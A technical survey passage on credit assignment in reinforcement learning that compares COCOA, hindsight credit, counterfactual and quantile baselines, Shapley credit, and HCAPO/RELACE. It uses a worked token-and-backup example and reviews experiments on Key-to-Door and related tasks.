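Proposition 2 of the paper covers the extreme case, in which each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The later state then reveals every earlier action. The hindsight probability is 1 for the action that the agent took and 0 for all others, so the coefficients are 1/π(aₜ | sₜ) − 1 and −1. Putting these into the second term of the estimator gives, for each later reward r,

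r × [ ∇π(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) − Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) ] = r ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

because the probabilities add up to 1 and the gradient of their sum is zero. The result is REINFORCE without a baseline. All the work of training a hindsight classifier has then gained nothing.

This result applies to language agents, which normally choose their next command based on a transcript that contains all their earlier commands, so the transcript is their state. Meulemans and colleagues make the same point about agents that summarise their history in a recurrent network. A good summary helps the agent act well, but it also lets a classifier recover the earlier actions.

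Milder versions of this problem occur in many other environments. In a simulation with continuous positions, almost any change of action leads to a slightly different state. Meulemans and colleagues compare a violin with a keyboard. A small change in finger position alters the pitch of a violin, but not of a keyboard, as long as the player hits the right key. State-conditional credit treats the exact finger position as equally important on both.

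### Less detail, less variance

Theorem 3 ranks the possible outcomes by variance. The less an outcome reveals about earlier actions, the lower the variance of the gradient, as long as the outcome is still fully predictive of the reward:

reward ≤ more detailed outcome ≤ whole state ≤ REINFORCE

The proof averages REINFORCE's update over all episodes that end in the same state, which gives the state-conditional update. Averaging that over all states with the same reward gives the reward-conditional update. Each step preserves the mean and reduces the variance.

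The theorem assumes that only the final step carries a reward and that training adjusts only the first action. It also compares COCOA with REINFORCE without a baseline, which few people would use. The token task shows how REINFORCE with a baseline compares. The table gives the variance that each choice contributes to an episode's gradient when the final state shows both the token and the copied files.

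| Estimator | Token choice | Backup choice |
|---|---|---|
| COCOA, conditioned on the reward | 0.0225 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Hindsight credit, conditioned on the state | 0.1025 | 0.125 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 0.1025 | 0.125 |

COCOA can have higher variance than REINFORCE with a baseline, because COCOA does not centre the rewards. If the reward were 11 for success and 10 for failure, COCOA's update to the token logit would be +3.3 or −3, with the same mean of 0.15 and a variance of about 9.9. REINFORCE with a baseline of 10.5 would still have a variance of 0.04. Centring the rewards first solves this, as it does for hindsight credit assignment.

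To test whether the ranking holds more generally, Meulemans and colleagues built random decision trees with six actions per state and a reward for every action. They varied how many next states neighbouring branches shared. With no shared states, state-conditional credit had the same variance as REINFORCE, as Proposition 2 predicts. Its variance fell as branches shared more states. They also added irrelevant detail to the outcome by splitting each reward value into several arbitrary groups. The variance rose with the number of groups.

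Another theorem in the paper helps explain the extra noise. Each update pushes the policy toward producing the observed outcome more often. If the outcome is success, the update promotes every way of succeeding. If the outcome is success with copied files, the update promotes only successes with copies and makes successes without copies less likely. This continues until an episode succeeds without copies and its update pushes the other way.

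### Learning the coefficients

In practice, COCOA learns its coefficients with the same kind of classifier as hindsight credit assignment, except that the classifier takes a later rewarding outcome as input instead of a later state. It still has to be updated as the policy changes.

A plain network that received only the state and the outcome performed poorly. Meulemans and colleagues suspected that the changing policy was the cause, so they added the policy's action scores as an input. These scores depend only on the state, so adding them does not change the correct output. The design that worked multiplies the scores by weights that depend on the state and the outcome, so the network can easily reproduce the policy's probabilities, which are the correct output for actions that do not contribute to the outcome.

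Two versions of COCOA were tested. COCOA-reward uses the reward's value as the outcome. COCOA-feature first trains a network to predict rewards from states and actions, then uses the network's last internal layer as the outcome. A penalty on the network's weights tends to remove details that don't help predict the reward, such as the copied files.

COCOA-feature learns these features from episodes played with a random policy and then freezes them. A useful side effect is that the features don't pick up the trained agent's habits. For example, if that agent nearly always makes a backup when it has the token, a network trained on the agent's own episodes could wrongly associate the backup with success. But a random policy rarely succeeds at a hard task, so it may provide few rewards to learn from.

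### Finding the key among the apples

The main experiment uses a one-dimensional version of the Key-to-Door task. The agent can pick up the key only at the first step, each apple is worth one of two random amounts, and opening the door with the key gives a treasure.

At the longest distance, 100 steps, the treasure, which is the reward for picking up the key, is worth 0.04. Each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18, so collecting all of them yields about 10, and this total varies by about 0.8 between episodes. That variation is twenty times the value of the treasure.

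The task is simple enough for dynamic programming to compute the true policy gradient, values and contribution coefficients. Meulemans and colleagues could therefore separate a method's inherent limits from errors in its learned models. They ran each method with 30 random seeds.

With exact coefficients, COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately, as quickly as a method using a critic with perfect action values. State-conditional hindsight credit performed only slightly better than REINFORCE and did not learn to pick up the key consistently. With learned models, both versions of COCOA needed fewer episodes than any other method, including the one using a learned critic.

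State-conditional credit failed because of spurious contributions. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the method credits the key choice for every apple. For an agent that takes the key half the time and collects all the apples, this shifts the gradient estimate for the key logit up or down by about 5 in each episode, while the true gradient is about 0.01. COCOA with exact coefficients removes this noise by multiplying the apple rewards by zero.

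The apples also make a critic's learning target noisy, even though they have nothing to do with the key, because the critic must learn the expected sum of all future rewards. As the row of apples grew from 20 to 100 steps, the share of treasures collected fell for every other method but stayed fairly steady for COCOA.

COCOA can tolerate imperfect coefficients. When Meulemans and colleagues multiplied the outputs of exact models by random errors, COCOA was about as sensitive to the errors as a critic that supplies action values. Its gradient was still better than those of state-conditional credit and REINFORCE with a value baseline over a wide range of errors.

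In another experiment, the treasure turned into poison after 60,000 episodes. COCOA-feature adapted almost at once, because it had already learned which actions led to the treasure and only the sign of the reward had changed. COCOA-reward had to learn about a new reward value, and the critics had to relearn their values for every state on the way to the treasure. A similar change would occur if a token that used to help started to trigger a penalty.

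### Sorting out several tasks at once

The key-to-door results show how well the agents learn and how accurate their gradients are. Meulemans and colleagues' second task, task interleaving, also shows which actions get credit for which rewards. The agent works on problems from five contexts in a mixed order. In each problem, it chooses between a right and a wrong object, but the reward arrives only later, often after the agent has made choices in other contexts.

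Over five runs, both versions of COCOA made more correct choices than the other methods. Meulemans and colleagues then plotted the average size of the learned coefficients for every pair of contexts. For COCOA-reward, choices in one context had sizeable coefficients only for rewards in the same context. State-conditional credit didn't separate the contexts. This is direct evidence that a learned classifier can give little credit to actions that did not affect a reward. Most experiments on the earlier methods did not measure this. The task is still easier than the backup and token case, because choices in different contexts did not tend to occur together.

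COCOA-reward can separate the contexts here because their rewards have different values. The paper's reward-aliasing experiment removes this difference in the key-to-door task by making the treasure worth the same as one kind of apple. COCOA-reward then performed noticeably worse, while COCOA-feature still did well because its features distinguish a treasure from an apple.

A rough calculation shows how much harder the aliased task is. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and always tries the door. When the treasure has its own value, the key's coefficient for it is 1 / 0.5 − 1 = +1. When about 50 apples have the same value as the treasure, an agent with the key sees that value 51 times on average, compared with 50.5 under the usual policy. The coefficient is then 51 / 50.5 − 1, or about 0.01. The estimate is still correct on average, because the coefficient now applies to about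 50 rewards instead of one. But the classifier has to distinguish a probability of 50.5% from one of 50%, and the apples add noise to the estimate again.

### When every reward is different

COCOA-reward also becomes as noisy as state-conditional credit if every final state has its own reward value, because the reward then identifies the state. Meulemans and colleagues expect this mainly with continuous rewards with no randomness.

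A small penalty for making the backup is enough to show the effect. Suppose the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.01 if the agent made a backup. The agent must then have made a backup if the final reward is 0.99, and not if it is 1.00. The backup's coefficient is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its updates are roughly +0.5 or −0.5, even though the advantage being estimated is only −0.005. Penalties for the number of commands or the time taken could have a similar effect in agent training.

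One remedy is to group nearby rewards. If the outcome records only whether the reward is close to 1 or close to 0, the backup's coefficient is again 0 and the noise disappears. The estimate is now slightly biased, because the agent no longer learns that the backup reduces the reward by 0.01. Adding random noise to the classifier's reward input has a similar effect. In both cases, the designer has to decide which differences in reward are too small to matter.

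### A single pass-or-fail reward

Language agents often get a single reward at the end, 1 if their work passes a test and 0 if it fails. With success as the outcome, the probabilities in the coefficient are the action value and the value of the state, so

w(s, a, success) = Q(s, a) / V(s) − 1 = A(s, a) / V(s)

For the token this is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and for the backup it is 0. COCOA-reward therefore treats both correctly even when the transcript records the backup, which state-conditional hindsight credit can't do.

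But the equation also shows that, with a single final reward, COCOA's coefficient is the advantage divided by the value of the state. In the key-to-door task, COCOA was easier to learn than a critic because it could ignore the rewards from the apples. Here there are no other rewards to ignore, so there is less reason to expect the classifier to do better than a critic. COCOA-reward is then also the same as the corrected return-conditional formula in the appendix to the 2019 paper on hindsight credit assignment, since the reward and the return are the same number.

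Successes may also be scarce. When the reward for failure is 0, a failed episode leaves the policy unchanged, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that COCOA-reward can learn its coefficients only from rewarded observations made under the current policy. If 2% of episodes succeed, 1,000 episodes contain about 20 successes. The share of successes that contain a backup then has a standard error of 0.11, and the backup's coefficient has a standard error of 0.22, more than a third of the token's true coefficient of 0.6. These figures assume that all 20 successes passed through the same state, but two transcripts are rarely the same, so the classifier must also learn which situations are alike.

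Scoring failure as −1 would let failed episodes contribute to the update too. In the original token task, the token logit would then change by +0.3 after every episode. This helps much less when 98% of episodes fail, because failed episodes then differ little from the average episode.

To make up for scarce rewards, Meulemans and colleagues suggest learning from all states, rewarded or not, and then averaging the state coefficients as in the backup calculation above. The averaging requires a model of which other states could have brought the same reward. This model is at least as hard to learn as the hindsight classifier and also needs rewarded episodes. They outline a way to learn a compressed description of states, which would make the model easier to learn, but they did not test this method.

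COCOA is better suited to an agent whose work has to pass several separate tests, because it could give the token credit only for the tests that require it. If every test gives the same reward, the aliasing problem recurs, so the outcome would have to identify the test.

Summing over all possible actions is another obstacle, since a language agent can write an enormous number of commands. The paper gives a version that instead samples a few alternative actions from the policy, which keeps the estimate unbiased but adds variance.

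COCOA also doesn't separate luck from contribution within a single episode. It gives the token the same coefficient after every success, including those in which the agent would have succeeded anyway. Zhang similarly argues that when language models score past actions in hindsight, knowing the outcome does not by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution. Meulemans and colleagues suggest, as future work, a version that holds the luck fixed.

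### Later tests by other researchers

In *Combining Two Hindsight Approaches in Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, Szilágyi (2024) built COCOA-reward on top of recurrent PPO and added a version that tries to account for luck. Szilágyi tested them on a key-to-door task of 10 or 20 steps, with five seeds for each setting. Each step between the key and the door gave a random reward of −1, 0 or 1, and opening the door with the key gave 10.

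Plain recurrent PPO did better than both versions of COCOA, mainly because it was more stable. COCOA was very sensitive to its settings, and the policy often became so nearly deterministic that the calculation became numerically unstable. COCOA learned faster than PPO in a few lucky runs. The version that accounted for luck did not do significantly better than the other. Training the classifier was slow because it uses every pair of an earlier and a later step, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the episode's length.

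These results reflect the difficulty of implementing COCOA more than its limits. The task also gave COCOA less room to help than the original did. Over 20 steps, the random rewards vary by about 3.5 in total, so the reward of 10 stands out clearly. In the original task, the noise was twenty times as large as the treasure.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) compares ten methods, including COCOA, with a new one that replays episodes in a simulator with some actions changed. In the paper's SkillLuck task, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where the reward is a coin toss. Without added noise, several of the older methods matched or beat the new one. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method did best and all the others got worse.

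In their Combinatorial Lock task, the agent must make the right choice at every step to earn the full reward, and stopping early earns up to half as much. Every run started with one successful episode to learn from. None of the older methods, including COCOA, still worked when the lock was 15 steps long. This is a serious failure on such a short task. But every action on the successful path is necessary, so the task tests whether a method can spread credit over a chain of actions, not whether it can ignore habitual actions that don't affect the reward.

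Li and colleagues also evaluate the methods on a task where only the first of 100 actions matters and every reward contains noise with a standard deviation of 10. They judge that COCOA correctly gives zero credit to the actions that have no effect but fails to credit the first action. In theory, exact coefficients would give that action the right credit on average. But the right first action raises the average final reward only from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses it half the time, even a final reward of 10 raises the probability that it made the right choice only from 50% to 52%. COCOA-reward also does not distinguish the final reward from the other noisy rewards in the episode, which brings the probability even closer to 50%. A classifier trained on a limited number of episodes will probably miss such a small difference, and the useful action will then get no credit.

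## Holding luck fixed and sharing credit among redundant causes

Hindsight ratios and contribution coefficients give the token the same credit after every success, although the agent would sometimes have succeeded without it. Judging a single episode requires determining whether the agent would have failed without the token if every chance event had stayed the same.

### The token's effect in one episode

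Answering this requires a model of the chance events. In a simple model, each episode draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent succeeds if u is below 0.8 when it has the token, or below 0.2 when it doesn't.

| Luck | Share of episodes | With the token | Without it | Effect of the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u below 0.2 | 20% | success | success | 0 |
| u from 0.2 to 0.8 | 60% | success | failure | 1 |
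| u above 0.8 | 20% | failure | failure | 0 |

The token decides the outcome in 60% of episodes, so its average effect is 0.6. An experiment can measure this average by making some agents request the token and others go without. No experiment can directly observe the counterfactual in the last column, because each episode shows only one of the two outcomes. If an agent had the token and succeeded, u was below 0.8, and the token was decisive with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. If it had the token and failed, the token made no difference. The backup changes nothing at any value of u, so its effect is zero in every episode, not only on average.

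Pan and Schölkopf's *Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates luck from skill but does not hold luck fixed. It splits an episode's return into the starting value, the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) and the changes in value that come from the environment (luck). A successful episode with the token and a backup splits into 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2. The token gets 0.3 whether or not it was decisive, because an advantage is an average effect.

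The 75% depends on the model. Suppose that agents without the token succeed when u is above 0.8, instead of below 0.2. The success rates are still 80% and 20%, but now the token helps in 80% of episodes and hurts in the other 20%, and every success with the token depends on it. More episodes can't settle which model is right. The original model assumes, plausibly for an access token, that luck good enough to succeed without the token is also good enough to succeed with it.

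Training does not need the answer, because the average effect is 0.6 in both models. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues make this argument in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the example of a drug that raises the recovery rate from one third to two thirds. In their first model the drug never harms anyone, and in their second it harms a third of patients. The average credit for giving the drug is the same in both, but the squared credit averages 1/6 in the first and 1 in the second. They conclude that training should prefer the model that gives the least noise, even if its counterfactuals are wrong.

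### Baselines that use later information

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate their method with Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her partner Megan is very good. REINFORCE would reinforce everything Alice did. An ordinary baseline doesn't help much, since Alice's team seemed to have an even chance before the game. But the game reveals how good Megan is. A baseline that takes this into account puts the chance of winning close to 1, which leaves almost no credit for Alice's mistakes.

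Later events may depend on the action, which a baseline must not. Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) therefore allows later information only if it is independent of the action. Let Φ be a summary of the episode, including what happened after the action. The action's credit is

R − V(s, Φ)

where V(s, Φ) is the expected return from state s given Φ. If Φ and the action are independent given the state, this estimate is unbiased. Knowing Φ then leaves the action's probabilities as the policy set them, so the baseline term averages to zero, just as it does for V(s). The mean squared credit is also no higher than with V(s), because Φ can only improve the best prediction of the return.

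When Φ depends on the action, Mesnard and colleagues prove that multiplying the baseline by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ) removes the bias. Setting Φ to the return gives the return-conditional estimator from hindsight credit assignment. CCA chooses Φ so that this ratio is 1, so it doesn't have to divide by a learned probability.

In the token task, suppose u can be read from a log after the episode. For an agent that requests the token half the time, the baseline is 1 when u is below 0.2, 0.5 when u is between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0 when u is above 0.8. Requesting the token gets a credit of +0.5 in the middle range and 0 elsewhere, which averages to the true advantage of 0.3. The token choice contributes 0.015 to the gradient's variance, compared with 0.04 for REINFORCE with a baseline and 0.0225 for COCOA. At the backup choice, the state and u together determine the outcome, so the baseline equals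 the return and the backup always gets zero credit.

The independence requirement matters most for acquisitions. If Φ also records whether the agent held the token at the end, the baseline for the token request equals the return in every episode, and the request gets no credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness, since the whole return is attributed to chance. It removes credit from the useful token, whereas most failures of earlier methods added credit to the useless backup.

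CCA therefore trains Φ with two opposing losses. A hindsight network takes the whole episode as input and outputs a value of Φ for each step. The first loss trains the network to make Φ useful for predicting the return. A classifier predicts the action from the state and Φ, and the second loss penalises the hindsight network whenever Φ makes the classifier's probabilities differ from the policy's.

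### Apples worth 1 or 10

Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a task with a single choice. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and must pick the same number, but random noise corrupts its reward. A feedback signal mixes the noise with the agent's choice. Ordinary policy gradients performed much worse as the noise grew, while CCA was largely unaffected. However, CCA did worse when there was very little noise than when there was more, because Φ still contained some information about the action. Weakening the independence penalty made CCA far worse, which shows that such leaks can do harm even in a simple task.

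The main test is a version of Key-to-Door with ten apples and a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key. In each episode, the apples are either all worth 1 or all worth 10. An agent that collects every apple earns 10 or 100 before it reaches the door, and an ordinary baseline predicts 55. The table shows how much credit the choice about the key receives.

| Episode | Ordinary baseline | Baseline that knows the apples' value |
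|---|---|---|
| Key and door, apples worth 10 | +46 | +1 |
| No key, apples worth 10 | +45 | 0 |
| Key and door, apples worth 1 | −44 | +1 |
| No key, apples worth 1 | −45 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the apples' value almost completely hides the effect of the key. Across ten runs, CCA quickly and consistently learned to fetch the key and open the door, while a standard actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. CCA also beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment, and when every apple was worth 1, it did as well as the actor-critic.

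Mesnard and colleagues also checked which steps the hindsight network used in one version of CCA. It attended most to the steps just after the agent collected an apple, which reveal the apples' value, and very little to the door. This is good evidence that the method had learned to separate luck from the effect of the key.

A harder test was task interleaving with up to six tasks, whose rewards ranged from 2 to 100. CCA learned all of them in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had learned only the two with large rewards, and the hindsight methods had learned almost nothing on the others.

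In all these tasks, the agent can observe its luck after the fact. A language agent sometimes can too, for example when the log shows that a server was down. But if only the final pass/fail result reveals the luck, Φ helps little. That result can't serve as Φ because it depends on whether the agent had the token.

### Estimating luck from the return

*Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates luck by comparing the return with other returns for the same action. A network learns the distribution of returns for every action in every state. If an action earns more than it would 90% of the time, the luck level is 0.9. The baseline is the return at that luck level, averaged over the policy's possible actions. If the learned distributions are exact, the credit is unbiased and has no more variance than with an ordinary value baseline. Inexact distributions can bias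 the credit, whereas an inexact value baseline adds no bias. A second version also uses later information to estimate luck. On a drive home, for instance, bad weather slows the traffic on every route, so knowing the weather helps in judging the choice of route.

In the token task the luck level is 1 − u, so the method makes the same assumption as the first model above. The outcome narrows u only to a range. After a success with the token, u could be anything below 0.8, and an agent without the token would have succeeded in a quarter of that range. The averaged baseline is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the token's credit is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. After a failure with the token, the credit is 0. The token's average credit is therefore 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, and the variance falls to 0.0056.

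But this calculation uses the success rates with and without the token, and anyone who knows those rates can give the token its advantage of 0.3 directly, with no variance. So quantiles add little to a good critic when there is a single pass-or-fail reward. They are more useful when returns vary widely.

### Causes that can replace each other

So far the token has been the only thing that raises the chance of success. In a longer task, an agent may have a second opportunity to get it. Suppose that an agent that skips the token early gets it later with probability 0.9. Its chance of success after skipping is

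0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

so the early request raises the chance only from 0.74 to 0.80. Its effect is 0.06, a tenth of what it was. With luck held fixed, the early request is decisive in 6% of episodes, in which the agent would not have got the token later and u falls in the middle range.

This assumes that the agent can react to the missing token. An agent that got the token early had no reason to request it again. If the comparison kept those later actions as recorded, the agent would never get the token, and the effect of the early request would be 0.6 again. Both figures are correct, but only the first allows the agent's later actions to change. An advantage gives the first figure because it depends on what the agent would do next. CCA does too, because it treats the agent's later choices as part of chance.

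A different problem arises when the agent has two tokens but needs only one. Its chance of success is 0.8 with either or both and 0.2 with neither. Removing either token alone leaves the chance at 0.8, so each token's measured effect is 0, although together they raise the chance by 0.6.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, divide the whole gain. They add the contributors one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over all possible orders. Whichever token comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets

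½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3

A backup adds nothing to the chance of success in any order and gets 0.

This difference already matters for teams of language-model agents. Zhang lists two methods, C3 and CCPO, that remove one contribution at a time, and one, SCAR, that uses Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from Shapley values but approximates them by removing one agent at a time, because the full calculation requires too much computation. If two agents each fetched a sufficient token, this approximation would credit neither for it.

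### Shapley credit for the steps of an episode

Li and colleagues apply Shapley values to the actions in a single episode. They use a structural causal model, in which every state, action and reward is a fixed function of what came before and an independent random input:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

and similarly for actions and rewards. For a set Z of actions, let R_Z be the return in a simulated episode where a baseline policy chooses those actions afresh. The value of the set is the observed return minus the simulated one:

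v(Z) = R − R_Z

The credit for the action at step t is then

φₜ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ v(Z ∪ {t}) − v(Z) ]

where the sum runs over all sets of actions that leave out step t. The weights average over every order in which one could replace the T actions. Thirty actions have about a billion possible sets, so the method samples a few and uses each simulated episode to update the credit of every action. The resulting credits take the place of rewards in PPO.

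The simulation holds luck only partly fixed. It reuses a step's recorded random events if the simulated state and action match the recorded ones, and otherwise draws new events for that step. If the simulation removes the backup, the last choice before the reward, it draws a new outcome, which is a success 80% of the time for an agent with the token. This comparison gives the backup a credit of +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, the same noisy credit that a critic gives. With a single shared u, the credit would be zero in both cases.

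The same thing happens whenever the state records the backup, as a language agent's transcript does. Li and colleagues prove that an action with no effect gets no credit, but the proof requires that changing the action never changes the simulated return. The backup doesn't meet this condition, because skipping it draws new luck. They argue that this assumption restricts only how one represents the task. This is true for average effects, but the counterfactuals depend on the representation, as the two models of u showed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that new luck weakens the reduction in variance.

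### Does Shapley credit preserve the best policy?

Li and colleagues claim that replacing rewards with Shapley credits leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The credits in an episode add up to the observed return minus the return with every action replaced by one from a baseline policy. If the baseline policy is fixed, its expected return is constant, so maximising the total credit is the same as maximising the return.

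In training, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. The observed and simulated returns then have the same average, so the credits sum to zero on average for every policy. The proof treats the gradient of the baseline's expected return as zero, which is wrong when the baseline changes with the policy.

A related lemma states that weighting each action by its own credit gives the true policy gradient, but the proof shows this only for weighting every action by the sum of all the credits. For example, suppose an agent must request a token and then present it, and does each with probability 0.5. Once the agent holds the token, presenting it has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley credit for presenting it is the equally weighted average of two cases. If the simulation keeps the request, presenting the token contributes 0.5. If the simulation draws the request again, the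 agent has no token to present half the time, so the contribution falls to 0.25. The credit is therefore 0.375, three quarters of the advantage.

More generally, with the agent's own policy as the baseline, an action's average credit is its advantage times a positive factor that depends on the state. The average credit therefore has the right sign, which matters most for training, but the factor can be small. In a chain of thirty necessary steps, each taken half the time, the last step's average credit is only about a fifteenth of its advantage.

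### Experiments with Shapley credit

Shapley credit did better than the older methods on the noisy SkillLuck task and the Combinatorial Lock, but it needed extra simulation. On SkillLuck it used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On the lock it worked at longer lengths only with a form of replay that revisits the parts of episodes with large credits. It also used 16 simulated episodes for each real one, so it needed fewer real episodes but not less simulation overall.

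The task closest to the token and the backup is very noisy, and only the first of its 100 actions matters. Shapley credit found the right first action in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

Li and colleagues attribute this partly to noise cancelling between the real and simulated episodes. In their algorithm, the noise can't cancel when the simulation changes the first action. The final reward depends on that action, so the state must record it, and the simulation then draws new noise for every later step. When the simulation changes an idle action instead, it draws new noise for only one step, and the rest cancels. The improvement therefore probably comes from making the credit for idle actions much less noisy, which would also help with backups.

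In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Li and colleagues computed the credit for each step of a perfect 13-step episode, without training an agent. When the baseline was an agent that acts at random, all the steps got fairly similar credit, because nearly all of them are necessary. When the baseline was an agent that already knows the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost none. Under both baselines, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door, though it came five steps earlier and earned no reward. The method can therefore credit the agent for picking up the key, but the amount depends on the baseline.

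All these tasks have a small number of states, and the method needs a simulator that it can reset.

Li and colleagues also object that earlier methods are not based on structural counterfactuals, and that "counterfactual" in that literature means conditioning on what happened later. This is fair for COCOA, whose contribution coefficients compare average frequencies, but less fair for CCA, because Mesnard and colleagues also use structural causal models. They prove that the per-action counterpart of V(s, Φ) equals a true counterfactual return, given that one has observed only Φ. The proof assumes that Φ is independent of the action because the action doesn't influence it, not because several influences cancel. CCA's counterfactual uses less of the episode because it conditions only on Φ, but an agent can estimate it without a simulator.

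### Redundant tokens in training and in explanations

Giving a redundant token little or no credit is correct for training. If the agent takes the second token with probability q, the effect of taking the first is 0.6 × (1 − q). When the agent always takes both, dropping either one does no harm, so each has zero effect. If the agent begins to drop the second token, the first token's effect and credit rise, so the agent doesn't learn to drop both.

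If the baseline is an agent that takes neither token, Shapley values would give each token 0.3 even when the agent always takes both. This becomes a problem if each token carries a penalty, say 0.1. An agent with both then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an agent with one earns 0.7. The second token's effect is −0.1, so training on advantages discourages taking it. Its Shapley credit is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training on that credit would teach the agent to keep collecting tokens it doesn't need. Li and colleagues avoid this in training by using the agent's own policy as the baseline.

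When the goal is to explain why an agent succeeded, saying that neither token mattered is misleading. Shapley values credit each token with 0.3, so together the tokens account for the gain of 0.6. But two tokens that each add 0.3 independently get the same values, and anyone deciding which permissions to revoke needs to tell the two cases apart. Revoking one of two independent tokens lowers the chance of success by 0.3, while revoking one of two redundant tokens has no effect unless the other is revoked too. For that decision, it is better to report the effect of removing each token alone and of removing both.

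## HCAPO and RELACE: a language model rescoring its own actions

The hindsight and counterfactual methods covered so far need something extra to judge an action after the fact, such as a trained classifier, a summary of the episode's luck or a simulator that can replay the episode. A language model can already assign a probability to any command in any context, so one can add the outcome to the prompt and check how probable the agent's own commands become. This takes a single pass because the model only scores existing text.

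*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), the first method in which a language model rescores its own actions. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) changed the calculation. Both methods try to approximate the hindsight ratio, and both add a correction to the GRPO score at each step.

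### HCAPO step by step

Once a group of episodes has finished, HCAPO works as follows:

1. It inserts the successful final state into the prompt for each earlier step.
2. The model scores the command that the agent gave at that step. The hindsight score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the command's word-pieces, so a long command doesn't score lower just for being long.
3. It divides each score by the mean score of all the steps in the episode and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives the weight ρ.
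4. It multiplies the weight by the discounted reward, using γ = 0.95.
5. It standardises the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO score.

The credit for step t of an episode with T steps is then

Aₜ = GRPO score + (ρₜ γᵀ⁻ᵗ R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation of the weighted rewards.

The third step departs from the theory. The true hindsight ratio divides by the action's probability under the policy, which Tan and colleagues consider intractable because an agent could write so many different commands. They note that this probability equals the action's hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes, and they substitute an average of the hindsight probabilities across the steps of the episode. The substitute averages over many actions under one outcome rather than one action under many outcomes, so there is no reason for the two averages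 to be equal.

### Four actions, scored both ways

RELACE keeps the denominator from the theory. It scores each command twice, once in the original prompt and once with the outcome added, and divides the hindsight score by the original score. It then divides this ratio by its average over the episode and clips the result to the same range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an agent completes a job in four actions. The table gives the weights before clipping.

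| Action | Original score | Hindsight score | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.8 |
| Make a backup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.8 |
| Request the token | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| Run the job | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.8 |

The hindsight scores average 0.85, so HCAPO gives the backup a weight of 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12 and the token request 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. RELACE's ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 1, and dividing by their average of 1.25 gives the backup 0.8 and the token request 1.6. Clipping then raises HCAPO's weight for the token request to 0.8 and lowers RELACE's to 1.2.

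HCAPO ranks the two actions in the wrong order, and the model's judgement isn't the cause. In the token-and-backup task, an agent that requests the token 30% of the time has a true hindsight probability of 0.63 for the request after a success, close to the 0.60 here. HCAPO lowers the request's score because the request was unlikely, even though knowing the outcome doubled its probability. It raises the backup's score because the agent nearly always makes one.

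This is worse than the noise in GRPO because it doesn't cancel. If the agent had run a rarer command instead of the backup, that command might have scored 0.05 and received the minimum weight of 0.8, although the true ratio is 1 for both choices. After a success, HCAPO therefore gives more credit to whichever choice the agent already prefers, which tends to entrench that preference.

The size of the error depends on the group. If half the episodes succeed and μ and σ are computed over all steps together, as in the paper's theoretical analysis, rather than separately at each time step, as in its formula, then the backup's total credit after a success is about 2.2 and the token's is 1.6, ignoring the discount. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues also raised each score to the power 1/5, which brings the scores closer together. The weights become 1.03 and 0.94 and the total credits about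 2.05 and 1.87, so the error is smaller but the order is still wrong.

Tan and colleagues noticed a related fault on household tasks. Their model easily identified the final cleaning of an object as useful but sometimes gave lower scores to preparatory steps, such as walking somewhere or opening a container. Acquisitions are also preparatory steps. Tan and colleagues offer an optional remedy, temporal smoothing, which averages each step's weighted reward with the next step's.

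RELACE uses smoothing throughout, and in the four-action example this undoes the benefit of the better ratio. The backup comes just before the token request, so it receives half of the request's weighted reward. The request receives half of the lower-weighted reward of the step after it. With RELACE's clipped weights and its discount of 0.6, the backup is 5% above its unweighted value and the token request is 5% below. An idle action that regularly comes right before a useful one would benefit in the same way.

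### From weights to credit

To turn the weights in the table into credit, RELACE compares each weighted return only with those of other actions that the agent took in the same state, a method it takes from GiGPO. It treats two observations as the same state if their text is at least 95% similar. A state that occurs only once gets no correction.

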